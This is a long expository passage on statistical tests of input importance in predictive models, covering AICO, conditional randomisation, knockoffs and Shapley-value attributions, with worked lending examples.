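The result of 61 out of 100 is weaker evidence if the analyst tested 20 inputs and this was the best result. If all 20 were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are related. A p-value of 0.018 is well above that threshold. The input would have needed at least 65 positive effects out of 100 to pass.

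This protection makes real effects easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, then accepts every input up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.018, and none of the others passes. Bonferroni accepts one input and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. The input with a p-value of 0.018 fails under Benjamini–Hochberg too, because its threshold is 0.0125. It would have passed if at least seven other inputs had p-values of 0.018 or less.

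The count of tests should include every test the analyst ran. Someone who tests 20 inputs in each of five customer groups has run 100 tests, even if the report mentions only one group.

### Significance and size

A small p-value can come from a large effect or a large test set. Masking raises the loss in 51 percent of cases throughout the table below.

| Test cases | Cases with a higher loss | p-value |
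|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 51,000 | below one in a billion |

With 10,000 cases, the result is significant at the 5 percent level, although the excess over an even split is only one percentage point. The result of 61 cases out of 100 has a similar p-value but an excess of 11 points. Neither excess measures how much the loss rises in each case, so the median effect and its confidence interval should be reported with the p-value.

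A significance test may rule out few of a model's inputs, as in Horel and Giesecke's study of house prices. They trained a network on 76,247 sales in Merced County, California, and 64 of its 68 inputs were significant at the 5 percent level. The test statistic was 1.64 for the last sale price and 0.057 for floor area, so the size of the statistic distinguished between inputs much better than significance did.

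Large test sets are still useful, because a small one can miss a real effect. If masking an input worsens the prediction in 52 percent of all cases, a test at the 5 percent level will detect the effect about 99 percent of the time with 10,000 cases, but only about a third of the time with 1,000. A high p-value from a small test set therefore doesn't rule out that the model relies on the input.

### Results with known answers

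Giesecke and colleagues checked AICO on simulated data with 19 inputs, of which 12 affect the outcome and 7 do not. The outcome is a sum of linear terms, a square, products, a sine and an exponential. Two of the relevant inputs have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, as do two of the irrelevant ones. The researchers trained a single-layer network on a million cases that explained over 99 percent of the variation in the outcome. In ten repetitions with 500,000 test cases each, AICO identified all 12 relevant inputs every time and never flagged an irrelevant one. With 500 test cases it also identified all 12 every time, but with 250 it missed some.

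A longer comparison used smaller samples, with 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases in each of 1,000 repetitions. The other methods were a test based on LOCO and two relatives of the conditional randomisation test, which replace an input with values simulated from the other inputs. All four methods flagged every relevant input in every repetition, but they differed in how often they also flagged irrelevant ones.

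| Test | Useless inputs flagged at 5% | Useless inputs flagged at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Holdout randomisation test | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Conditional permutation test | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| LOCO | 10.3% | 5.3% |

AICO has the lowest rates, but a test at the 5 percent level may flag 5 percent of useless inputs, so the holdout randomisation test performed as intended. Only the LOCO test was far off, at twice its nominal rate. AICO's rate is probably low because a network learns a little noise through a useless input, and masking the input removes that noise. The typical effect is then slightly below zero, so the test seldom rejects.

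AICO is also fast because testing 19 inputs takes 20 runs of the network on the test set and no retraining. In the main simulation, it was more than a thousand times faster than the next fastest test and four times faster than permutation importance. These times exclude training the original network.

The test did less well when the network had to predict a yes-or-no outcome from the same 19 inputs. Over 2,000 repetitions, it missed three of the real inputs 128, 149 and 153 times at the 5 percent level. At the 1 percent level, it flagged each useless input in 1 to 3.5 percent of repetitions. Each repetition had 500,000 test cases, so the misses weren't due to a shortage of test data. Giesecke and colleagues attribute them partly to the random starting weights, which lead to a different network each time. AICO's p-value accounts for randomness in the test set but not in training, so a firm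 that retrains its model has to run the test again.

The researchers also separate two meanings of a false finding. A network can gain some accuracy from an input that is useless in the real world, or appear to under the chosen masking. Flagging that input is then a mistake about the world but not about that network. To check the test's guarantee, they kept only networks in which a useless input's median effect was zero or less. Average rejection rates at the 5 percent level then ranged from 0.02 to 3.2 percent.

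### Thirty thousand credit-card holders

Giesecke and colleagues then applied AICO to 2005 data on 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese card issuer. The model, an average of 100 sets of decision trees, predicted default from 23 inputs. On 7,500 test cases, nine of the inputs were significant at the 1 percent level.

| Input | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Repayment status, September | 0.150 |
| Repayment status, August | 0.121 |
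| Repayment status, July | 0.095 |
| Repayment status, June | 0.059 |
| Repayment status, May | 0.037 |
| Repayment status, April | 0.030 |
| Marital status | 0.002 |
| Sex | 0.002 |
| Age | 0.0004 |

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An effect of 0.150 is equivalent to that probability falling from 80 to 69 percent when the analyst masks the input, and an effect of 0.002 to a fall from 80 to 79.8 percent. Yet the p-value for marital status is about 4 in 100 billion, and the p-value for sex is even smaller. A risk manager could ignore inputs with effects this small, but a fair-lending reviewer would have to consider them because the model uses sex, marital status and age, which are protected characteristics in US lending law.

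The bill and payment amounts were not significant, and most of their medians were negative. The median for the latest payment was −0.012, six times as far from zero as the median for marital status. These results do not show that the model ignores payments. The negative medians may come from using the mean as the reference value. A few very large payments pull the mean above what most customers pay, so masking makes a typical customer look like a better payer than they are. Since most customers do not default, this improves the prediction.

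The rules for reference values may also favour categorical inputs. Masking always changes a categorical value, but it can leave a continuous one almost unchanged. Eight of the nine categorical inputs were significant, compared with one of the 14 continuous ones. Recent repayment status may well be the best predictor of default anyway, but comparing it with payment amounts is not quite fair.

When the researchers repeated the test on the 4,029 single customers in the test set, education had a p-value of about 0.012. They take this as evidence that education helps predict default among single customers. The evidence is weak, because a Bonferroni correction for 23 inputs would require a p-value below about 0.002, even without counting the other groups they tested.

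A second application used about five million monthly records from 117,523 Californian mortgages. Records of the same loan are not independent, so the researchers averaged the loss over each loan's history and treated each loan as one observation. The loan's current state, such as up to date or 30 days late, had a median effect of 0.560. The borrower's original credit score had a median effect of only 0.0001, but its p-value was about 5 × 10⁻³⁶.

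### What the median and the reference value can hide

The test uses the median effect, so it can miss an input that matters greatly to a minority. Suppose 2 applicants in 100 have a missed payment, and the lender masks that input by setting it to zero. Nothing changes for the other 98, so at most 2 effects in 100 are positive. The test can't reject the null hypothesis, even if the model's predictions for those two applicants become useless. In principle, masking could make predictions much worse in 49 percent of cases without producing a significant result.

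Giesecke and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme cases can't distort it. When the extreme cases are the costly ones, as with fraud or large defaults, the analyst should also report the average effect. The analyst could also run the test separately on a group chosen in advance, such as applicants with a missed payment.

A different reference value can reverse the result. If the lender records missed payments as a yes-or-no input, AICO's usual rule flips each value, so the 98 applicants with clean records all get a missed payment. The model then predicts a higher risk for them. Most of them will repay, so the loss rises in most cases and the test flags the input. Neither result is an error, because the first test compares each applicant's actual record with a clean one and the second compares it with its opposite.

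The reference value affects rankings too. In the 19-input simulation, AICO ranked a yes-or-no input with a coefficient of 5 first, while eight other measures ranked it sixth or seventh. Flipping the input changes the prediction by 5, and the median effect was almost exactly 5² = 25. If the reference value were the input's average of 0.5, the prediction would change by only 2.5 and the median effect would be about 6. Giesecke and colleagues advise against using the average for such inputs, partly because no real case has a value of 0.5. An analyst should therefore publish the reference values with the results and check whether other sensible choices lead to the same conclusions.

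Masking can also create unlikely cases, as shuffling does. In the simulation, two useless inputs, x15 and x16, had a correlation of 0.85. Setting x15 to its mean while x16 keeps an extreme value creates a case for which the network had little training data, so its prediction is unreliable. Over 2,000 repetitions of the main simulation, AICO flagged these two inputs 117 and 118 times at the 5 percent level, and flagged no other useless input more than twice.

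Giesecke and colleagues combined two remedies. They averaged the best three of five networks to reduce the effect of chance in training, and they replaced the fixed mean with a value predicted from the case's other inputs. The table gives counts out of 2,000 repetitions at the 5 percent level.

| | Usual version | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcome: times each useless input was flagged | 0 to 118 | 0 to 3 |
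| Yes-or-no outcome: times each useless input was flagged | 43 to 112 | 2 to 15 |
| Yes-or-no outcome: detections of the most often missed real input | 1,847 | 1,996 |

The improvement is large, but predicting the reference value from the other inputs also changes what the test measures. Two identical inputs would both have an effect of zero, as with conditional permutation, no matter how heavily the model relies on them.

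## Testing whether an input carries information the others lack

AICO tests whether a fitted model relies on an input. A firm deciding whether to buy a data source has a different question, which is about conditional independence. An input is conditionally independent of the outcome if it gives no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows the other inputs. In symbols:

Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ, which means p(y | xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) = p(y | x₋ⱼ)

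Y is the outcome, Xⱼ the input in question and X₋ⱼ all the other inputs. The equation means that the probabilities of the possible outcomes are the same with and without Xⱼ.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 renters and 1,000 homeowners.

| | Default rate, clean record | Default rate, missed payment | Default rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 4% of 500 | 20% of 500 | 12% |
| Owners | 4% of 900 | 20% of 100 | 5.6% |

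Renters default more than twice as often as owners, but only because more of them have missed payments. If a lender already has the payment record, knowing whether an applicant rents doesn't help it predict default.

Conditional independence is a property of the data, since its definition doesn't involve a model. A model could still use the renting column, just as a model can average two identical inputs even though neither adds information to the other. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives a less obvious example, in which one input is the exact difference of two others. Revenue, cost and profit are related in this way. Any two of them determine the third, so each is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other two, even if the outcome depends on revenue and cost. An analyst who dropped every input that failed such a test would drop all three and lose all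 the information they carry about the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest removing repeated inputs, or keeping one representative of each group, before testing.

### The conditional randomisation test

Candès and colleagues proposed a test that compares the real input with artificial versions of it. Suppose the lender wants to know whether utilisation helps predict default when income and missed payments are already known.

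1. Fit a model to the real data and compute a statistic that should be high if utilisation matters, such as the model's accuracy.
2. Model utilisation from income and missed payments, without looking at who defaulted. For applicants with an income of 40 and one missed payment, utilisation might be around 45, give or take 15.
3. Draw a random utilisation for each applicant from that distribution. The artificial column is related to the other inputs just as the real one is, but has no link of its own to default.
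4. Refit the model with the artificial column and compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times, and count how often an artificial column does at least as well as the real one.

p-value = (1 + number of draws with a statistic at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Suppose the model is 81.4 percent accurate with the real utilisation column. With each of 19 artificial columns in its place, the model is 81.6 percent accurate once and below 81.4 percent the other 18 times. The p-value is (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.10. If all 19 artificial columns had given lower accuracy than the real one, the p-value would have been 1/20 = 0.05. If utilisation adds nothing, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

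A result at the 5 percent level therefore requires at least 19 draws. With 20 inputs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, the lender would need at least 399 draws for each input, or 7,980 refits in all.

The test works with any statistic and any sample size, and its false-alarm rate is exact if the distribution in step 2 is correct (*CRT*, 2026). Analysts sometimes know that distribution, for instance because they assigned the input's values in an experiment. Otherwise, they may be able to estimate it well from cases without outcomes. A retailer, for example, might have purchase histories for millions of customers but know how only a few thousand responded to an offer. If the distribution is estimated, the false-alarm rate can exceed its nominal level by an amount that depends on the estimation error, and *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) gives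 a bound.

### Avoiding the refits

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) removed most of the computation. The analyst trains one model and computes its loss on the test set. The analyst then repeatedly replaces the input's column in the test set with artificial values, reruns the same model, and counts how often the loss is no higher than with the real values. The p-value formula stays the same, but the test needs 7,980 runs on the test set instead of 7,980 refits. The procedure is close to conditional permutation importance with an added p-value.

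This test is valid even when the model is poor. If an input adds no information to the others, its real and artificial values are interchangeable, so the model's loss is equally likely to be lower with either, even if the model uses the input heavily. But the test can't detect an informative input that a poor model has not learned to use.

Tansey and colleagues tried the test on 100 simulated data sets, each with 500 cases and 500 correlated inputs, of which 40 affected the outcome. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 10 percent. When they used ordinary shuffling instead of realistic draws, nearly 80 percent of the discoveries were false. Draws from an estimated distribution brought the rate much closer to the target but still missed it. To correct this, they refitted the model of each input on 100 resampled data sets and weighted the draws pessimistically wherever those models disagreed.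 This brought the rate close to 10 percent with little loss of power, which is the share of real effects that a test detects.

They also compared prediction models in a cross-validated version of the test, where each case is used to test a model trained without it. Power mostly rose with the model's accuracy. It was highest with the lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero. With the lasso, the test detected about 45 percent of the relevant inputs, although the true relationship was partly curved. With random forests it detected few, because a tree's prediction changes only when a value crosses one of its split points, and realistic draws are often too close to the real value for that. The researchers have no proof that the cross-validated version is valid, but its p-values were valid or conservative in their simulations.

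### A foundation model as the source of draws

The hard part of both tests is modelling each input from the others. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, used TabPFN for this. TabPFN is a model pretrained on many synthetic tables, and it can predict probabilities for any column of a new table from the other columns without further training. Salem used it both to predict the outcome and to draw 1,000 artificial versions of each input. The test statistic was the average logarithm of the probability that TabPFN assigned to the true outcome.

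Salem ran the test five times on each of 11 synthetic data sets, at a threshold of 5 percent. The test found every relevant input in every run on eight of the sets, including one where the outcome depended only on whether two inputs had the same sign. The table shows the other three sets and the two with the most false positives.

| Data set | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs, two with weak effects | 1.00 | 0.07 |
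| A relevant input and a correlated, irrelevant one | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Square, product, linear term and sine | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Arctangent of a ratio, plus a square | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sine of one input, with a near-copy of that input | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The false-positive rate of 0.10 on the set with correlated inputs could be due to chance. That set had four irrelevant inputs, so five runs produced 20 tests, of which two were false alarms. A test that worked perfectly would produce two or more about 26 percent of the time if the 20 results were independent. Over all the sets, the rates imply about 8 false alarms in 280 tests, or 3 percent. Salem suspects that TabPFN modelled the correlated inputs imperfectly, which is plausible, but five runs are too few to tell.

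Salem links the low power to nonlinear effects that involve several inputs. However, the test had full power on another set with a sine of a product and coefficients from 5 to 20. The sets with a power of 0.60 and 0.40 had the same amount of noise but coefficients of about 1, so weak effects probably explain the low power better than nonlinear effects do.

The simpler cause of the zero power is that the first input has almost no information of its own to detect. The second input was the first plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the first can be predicted from it to within about 0.1, while the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The formula for the linear set with correlated inputs contains the same near-copy, yet the test succeeded there in all five runs. Salem gives that correlation as about 0.7, but the formula implies 0.995. If 0.7 is right, the relevant input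 had much more information of its own in that set.

### Knockoffs

Candès and colleagues preferred a different method for data with thousands of inputs, because it requires fitting the model only once. The analyst creates an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for every input at once, without using the outcome. Swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Shuffled copies would not meet this requirement, because they are unrelated to the other inputs.

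The analyst then fits one model to the inputs and knockoffs together and computes a difference, W, for each input:

W = importance of the input − importance of its knockoff

An input that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target false discovery rate of q, the analyst looks for the smallest threshold t that satisfies

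(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and accepts every input with W ≥ t. Suppose that 20 inputs have a W of 3 or more and one has a W of −3 or less. The ratio is (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.10, so the analyst can accept all 20 at a target of 10 percent. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between inputs and outcome, as long as the knockoffs come from the correct distribution.

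Knockoffs are poorly suited to models with few inputs. Even with no strongly negative values, the ratio in the formula is 1 divided by the number of accepted inputs, so at a target of 10 percent the method accepts at least ten inputs or none. This is a problem for a credit model with 12 inputs but not in genetics, where Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of a data set on Crohn's disease. Knockoffs also don't give a p-value for any single input, and the model includes artificial columns that nobody would want in production. In Tansey and colleagues' simulations, a lasso with knockoffs found about 15 percent of the relevant inputs, a third as many as the cross-validated holdout test found with the same kind of model.

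### Measuring the loss of predictive power

None of these p-values shows how much an input is worth. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a quantity that does:

Importance = predictive power of the best possible model − predictive power of the best possible model without the input

Predictive power can be accuracy, the share of variation explained or another measure, and the definition also applies to groups of inputs. To estimate how much predictive power an input adds, the analyst trains one flexible model with the input and another without it, as in LOCO, and compares their performance. Williamson and colleagues developed a theory of when this estimate has a valid confidence interval.

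Neither model will be the best possible one, but small errors have little effect because, near the best model, the loss of predictive power grows with the square of the error. An error one tenth as large causes one hundredth of the loss. The main condition is that the models improve fast enough with more data. With 16 times as many cases, the typical error has to fall by more than half.

The confidence interval becomes unreliable when the importance is exactly zero, which is the null hypothesis. If an input is useless, the best model is the same with or without it. In large samples the two fitted models then make nearly the same predictions, so the difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio may not follow the usual bell curve. The analyst can avoid this by scoring the two models on separate halves of the test set, which keeps some sampling variation in the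 difference but reduces power. Williamson and colleagues had found this case difficult in earlier work, and their 2020 paper adds a separate test for it.

Retraining a large network for every input is slow. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a shortcut called lazy training. The analyst sets the input to its mean and adjusts the existing network instead of training a new one. The analyst computes how a small change in each weight would alter each prediction and assumes these effects add up. The analyst then solves for the weight changes that most reduce the prediction error, with a penalty on large changes. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) notes that the method doesn't work for random forests because it needs a model with gradients.

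Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extended the shortcut to yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated 5,000 cases with nine relevant inputs and one useless one. At the 5 percent level, the test flagged the useless input in 5.9 percent of data sets with linear effects and 4.7 percent of those with nonlinear effects. It detected each relevant input at least 96 percent of the time.

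They also trained a network to tell handwritten eights from nines and measured the importance of the bottom half of the image. Retraining gave 0.075, lazy training gave 0.129, and replacing the pixels with their averages without adjusting the network gave 1.050. The last number is 14 times the first because a network trained on whole images makes errors when half the image is removed that a retrained network would avoid.

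The speed advantage is less clear. The final adjustment took about 4.5 seconds for each part of the image, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but that excludes 30 earlier fits to choose the size of the penalty. If each of those fits took even half as long as the final adjustment, the shortcut was slower than retraining for this small network.

The theory also gives less support than the simulations do. Singh and colleagues use an ordinary z-test, but the variance in their formula is zero when the input is useless, the difficulty described above. Their proof also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n / log n, where n is the number of cases. This condition restricts growth and doesn't limit the size of any one network, but for 5,000 cases the expression is about 8, and the simulated networks had about 3,000 weights.

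### Why every method needs an assumption

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can avoid such assumptions. Suppose the other inputs are continuous, and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent for every distribution in which the input adds nothing. Then its power is also at most 5 percent against every distribution in which the input does add something. The test detects a useful input no more often than rejecting the null hypothesis at random one time in 20 would. More data do not help, because this is true at every sample size.

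Suppose, as an extreme case, that the digits of each applicant's income from the tenth decimal place onwards encoded their utilisation. Income would then determine utilisation, so once income was known, utilisation would add no information about default, however closely the two were related. Nobody believes this about real incomes, but no finite sample can rule out every code of this kind, so a test that allows for all of them can never reject with confidence.

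The problem disappears if the other inputs take only a few values. If payment record is the only other input, the lender can compare renters with owners separately among people with clean records and among people with missed payments. The problem also disappears if the lender wants to know whether an input is related to the outcome when the other inputs are ignored, because ordinary shuffling then gives a valid test without further assumptions.

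Each method therefore excludes some distributions in advance. Shah and Peters' test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the input and the outcome from the other inputs, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and checks whether the average product differs from zero. Both predictions must be reasonably good, but a very good one can make up for a weaker one. The test usually misses effects that average out. For example, if the outcome depends on the square of an input that is symmetric around zero and unrelated to the others, the average product is zero.

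| Method | What must be accurate | Fits of the outcome model for p inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional randomisation, K draws | Distribution of each input given the others | 1 + p × K |
| Holdout randomisation | Distribution of each input given the others | 1 |
| Knockoffs | Joint distribution of all inputs | 1, with twice as many inputs |
| Retraining | Outcome models with and without the input | 1 + p |
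| Generalised covariance measure | Average input and average outcome given the other inputs | p |

The choice depends on what the analyst can model best. A lender with a million applications but only 2,000 defaults probably knows more about how the inputs relate to each other than about what predicts default, so the randomisation tests suit it better.

Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, partly avoid the choice. They shuffle the input freely, recompute the prediction errors after each shuffle, and divide the average product of the errors by its standard error. The test is exact if the input is unrelated to both the outcome and the other inputs, however bad the predictions are. If the input is related to the other inputs, the test is approximately valid in large samples, under conditions much like those of Shah and Peters. This is useful when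 an analyst tests many inputs and doesn't know which overlap with the rest.

### Testing the model or testing the data

A validator at a bank wants to know whether a credit model uses the applicant's postcode. The model also has the applicant's branch and telephone area code, which together contain nearly the same information. A test of conditional independence will probably give a high p-value, because postcode adds little to the other two. The model may still rely on postcode, so the validator should change only that input and see whether the scores change, then use AICO to test whether the model's accuracy depends on it.

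The holdout randomisation test can mislead here because it uses the bank's own model. A low p-value shows that the model relies on postcode, since the loss could not have changed otherwise. But the p-value may also be high when the model relies on postcode without gaining any accuracy from it.

A marketing analyst at a retailer is deciding whether to buy household income data to add to the firm's purchase histories. Masking would mislead here, because a model can rely on income data even when the purchase histories carry the same information. The analyst should get a trial sample and run the holdout test on it. If the p-value is low, the next step is to train models with and without the new data and compare the profits. Suppose the firm writes to 100,000 customers, and better targeting raises the response rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. At a profit of 30 each, the 100 extra orders bring in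 3,000, so data that cost 10,000 are not worth buying even if the p-value is very small.

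## Dividing one prediction among its inputs

The measures so far describe an input's effect over many cases, whereas an attribution explains a single prediction. The refused loan applicant scored 580, 70 points less than a reference applicant with an income of 50, a utilisation of 30 and no missed payments. An attribution assigns part of that gap to each input. The ten-point interaction between utilisation and missed payments is the hard part to assign.

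The table shows the lender's score for every mixture of the two people.

| Values taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 650 |
| Income | 640 |
| Utilisation | 630 |
| Missed payments | 620 |
| Income and utilisation | 620 |
| Income and missed payments | 610 |
| Utilisation and missed payments | 590 |
| All three | 580 |

### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which uses a simple model to approximate a complicated one near a single case.

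1. Treat each input as a switch, which is on when the input keeps its actual value and off when the analyst removes or replaces it. In a text, each word is a switch.
2. Turn off random sets of switches and run the fitted model on each altered case.
3. Give more weight to altered cases that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to these outputs, making the weighted squared error as small as possible.

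The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients, which depend on weights the analyst has to choose. If all eight mixtures in the loan table have equal weight, the coefficients are −10 for income, −25 for utilisation and −35 for missed payments. If a mixture's weight is instead divided by ten for each switched-off input, they become −10, −29 and −39. Utilisation and missed payments each count for more because most of the weight is now on mixtures that include the other. The coefficients also add up to −78 instead of −70, because the linear model starts from 658 instead of 650.

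LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on unseen posts. They found that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably fail on text from other sources.

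A linear model can't describe a model that curves sharply even near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered cases and showing this to the user. The altered cases are also random, so a second run can give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

### Averaging over every order

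In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. To apply it to the loan, the analyst starts with the reference applicant and changes the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each change moves the score. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over every possible order of changes.

| Order of changes | Income | Utilisation | Missed payments |
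|---|---|---|---|
| Income, utilisation, missed payments | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Income, missed payments, utilisation | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Utilisation, income, missed payments | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Utilisation, missed payments, income | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Missed payments, income, utilisation | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Missed payments, utilisation, income | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Average | −10 | −25 | −35 |

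Every row adds up to −70. The ten-point interaction goes to whichever changes later, utilisation or missed payments. Each changes later in three of the six orders, so each gets five points on average.

The general formula groups orders that have the same inputs before input j:

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Utilisation comes first in 1/3 of the orders, after only income in 1/6, after only missed payments in 1/6, and last in 1/3, so its value is −20 × (1/3 + 1/6) − 30 × (1/6 + 1/3) = −25.

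The case for this rule rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- The attributions add up to the whole gap (efficiency).
- Two inputs with the same effect, whatever else has changed, get the same amount (symmetry).
- An input that never changes the output gets zero (dummy).
- If the output is a sum of parts, an input's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts (additivity).

Shapley proved that only his rule meets all four conditions. The loan formula shows why. The gap is the sum of four parts: −10 for income, −20 for utilisation, −30 for missed payments and −10 for the interaction. Additivity lets the analyst divide each part separately. Under the dummy condition, each of the first three parts goes entirely to its own input, and income gets nothing from the interaction. Utilisation and missed payments play identical roles in the interaction, so by symmetry and efficiency each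 gets −5 from it. The only possible totals are therefore −10 for income, −25 for utilisation and −35 for missed payments. The general proof breaks any model's output into parts of this kind.

Additivity is the hardest condition to defend. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a rule that meets every condition except additivity. It gives zero to inputs that have no effect and equal shares to the rest, so each input in the loan example would get −23.3. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, also find additivity unconvincing and prefer a later proof that replaces both additivity and the dummy condition with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if an input has at least as large an effect in one model as in another, its attribution is at least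 as large too, whatever else differs between the models. The Shapley value is also the only attribution method that satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together.

### Measuring influence by intervention

Quantitative input influence (QII) is Datta and colleagues' method for finding out which inputs a model uses. The analyst replaces one input with a random value from the data, keeps the other inputs the same, and measures the change in a quantity such as one person's outcome, the approval rate of a group, or the difference between two groups.

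In one example, a moving company's hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The model approves 20 percent of women. Randomising their gender leaves that rate unchanged, while randomising their lifting ability raises it. The model therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, even though the two are correlated. Which input the model uses can matter in court, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

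The correlation between a variable and a model's output doesn't show whether the model uses that variable. Datta and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 when gender was an input and 0.215 when it wasn't, but the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero.

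Changing one input at a time can miss joint effects. If a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing either input alone doesn't change the decision for someone young and poor. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no single input could affect the outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise whole sets of inputs and use the Shapley formula to combine the results.

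One example is "Mr. X", a 23-year-old whom a model classified as having a low income despite capital gains of over $14,000. The largest contributions to this prediction came from his marital status, his position in the household and his education. He might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason, because only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 are in the low-income class.

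### SHAP and its estimators

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one amount for each input. They applied the uniqueness result to all six methods. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Shapley values, with the model's average prediction as the base value. According to Asashiba and colleagues, SHAP is now the most common explanation method in practice.

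An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, which is 4,096 sets for 12 inputs and over a billion for 30. Each v(S) may itself be an average over many reference cases. Analysts therefore usually estimate the contributions, for example by averaging over randomly sampled orders. In the loan example, utilisation contributes −20 or −30 points, depending on the order, so an average over 10 random orders is typically off by about 1.6 points, and an average over 1,000 by about 0.16.

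Kernel SHAP uses a regression like LIME's but derives the weights from the Shapley formula:

weight of a set of size s = (p − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (p − s) ]

The regression must also match the base value and the actual prediction exactly. With 12 inputs, a set of one input gets about 250 times the weight of a set of six. With the loan's three inputs, all six intermediate mixtures have the same weight, and the regression gives −10, −25 and −35.

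Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Tree SHAP uses the number of training cases in each branch of a decision tree, so it needs no sampling. Deep SHAP approximates the attributions for a neural network by combining values for its small components, working backwards from the output.

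### The reference group

This division of the 70 points holds for one reference applicant. Suppose the lender adds a second reference applicant, who has an income of 30, a utilisation of 60 and one missed payment, and scores 555. Each input's attribution against both applicants is the average of its attributions against each one.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Utilisation | Missed payments |
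|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 650 | −10 | −25 | −35 |
| Second applicant | 555 | +10 | +15 | 0 |
| Both | 602.5 | 0 | −5 | −17.5 |

Income now gets zero because the refused applicant's income of 40 is the average of the two reference incomes. The formula still uses income exactly as before, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores an input. Kumar and colleagues add that a base value such as 602.5 may not be any real person's score, so it can be an odd standard of comparison.

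### Independent or conditional draws

With a reference group, the analyst also has to decide how to fill in the inputs outside S. There are two common definitions:

Independent: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all reference cases

Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

Suppose a simpler model subtracts 30 points for a missed payment and uses nothing else. The data also record whether a debt collector has called, which is true of exactly the 20 percent of applicants with a missed payment. The average deduction is 6 points, so an applicant with a missed payment scores 24 points below average. With independent draws, the missed payment gets −24 and the debt collector's call gets 0. With conditional draws, knowing about the call reveals the missed payment, so each gets −12, even though the model doesn't use the debt-collector column.

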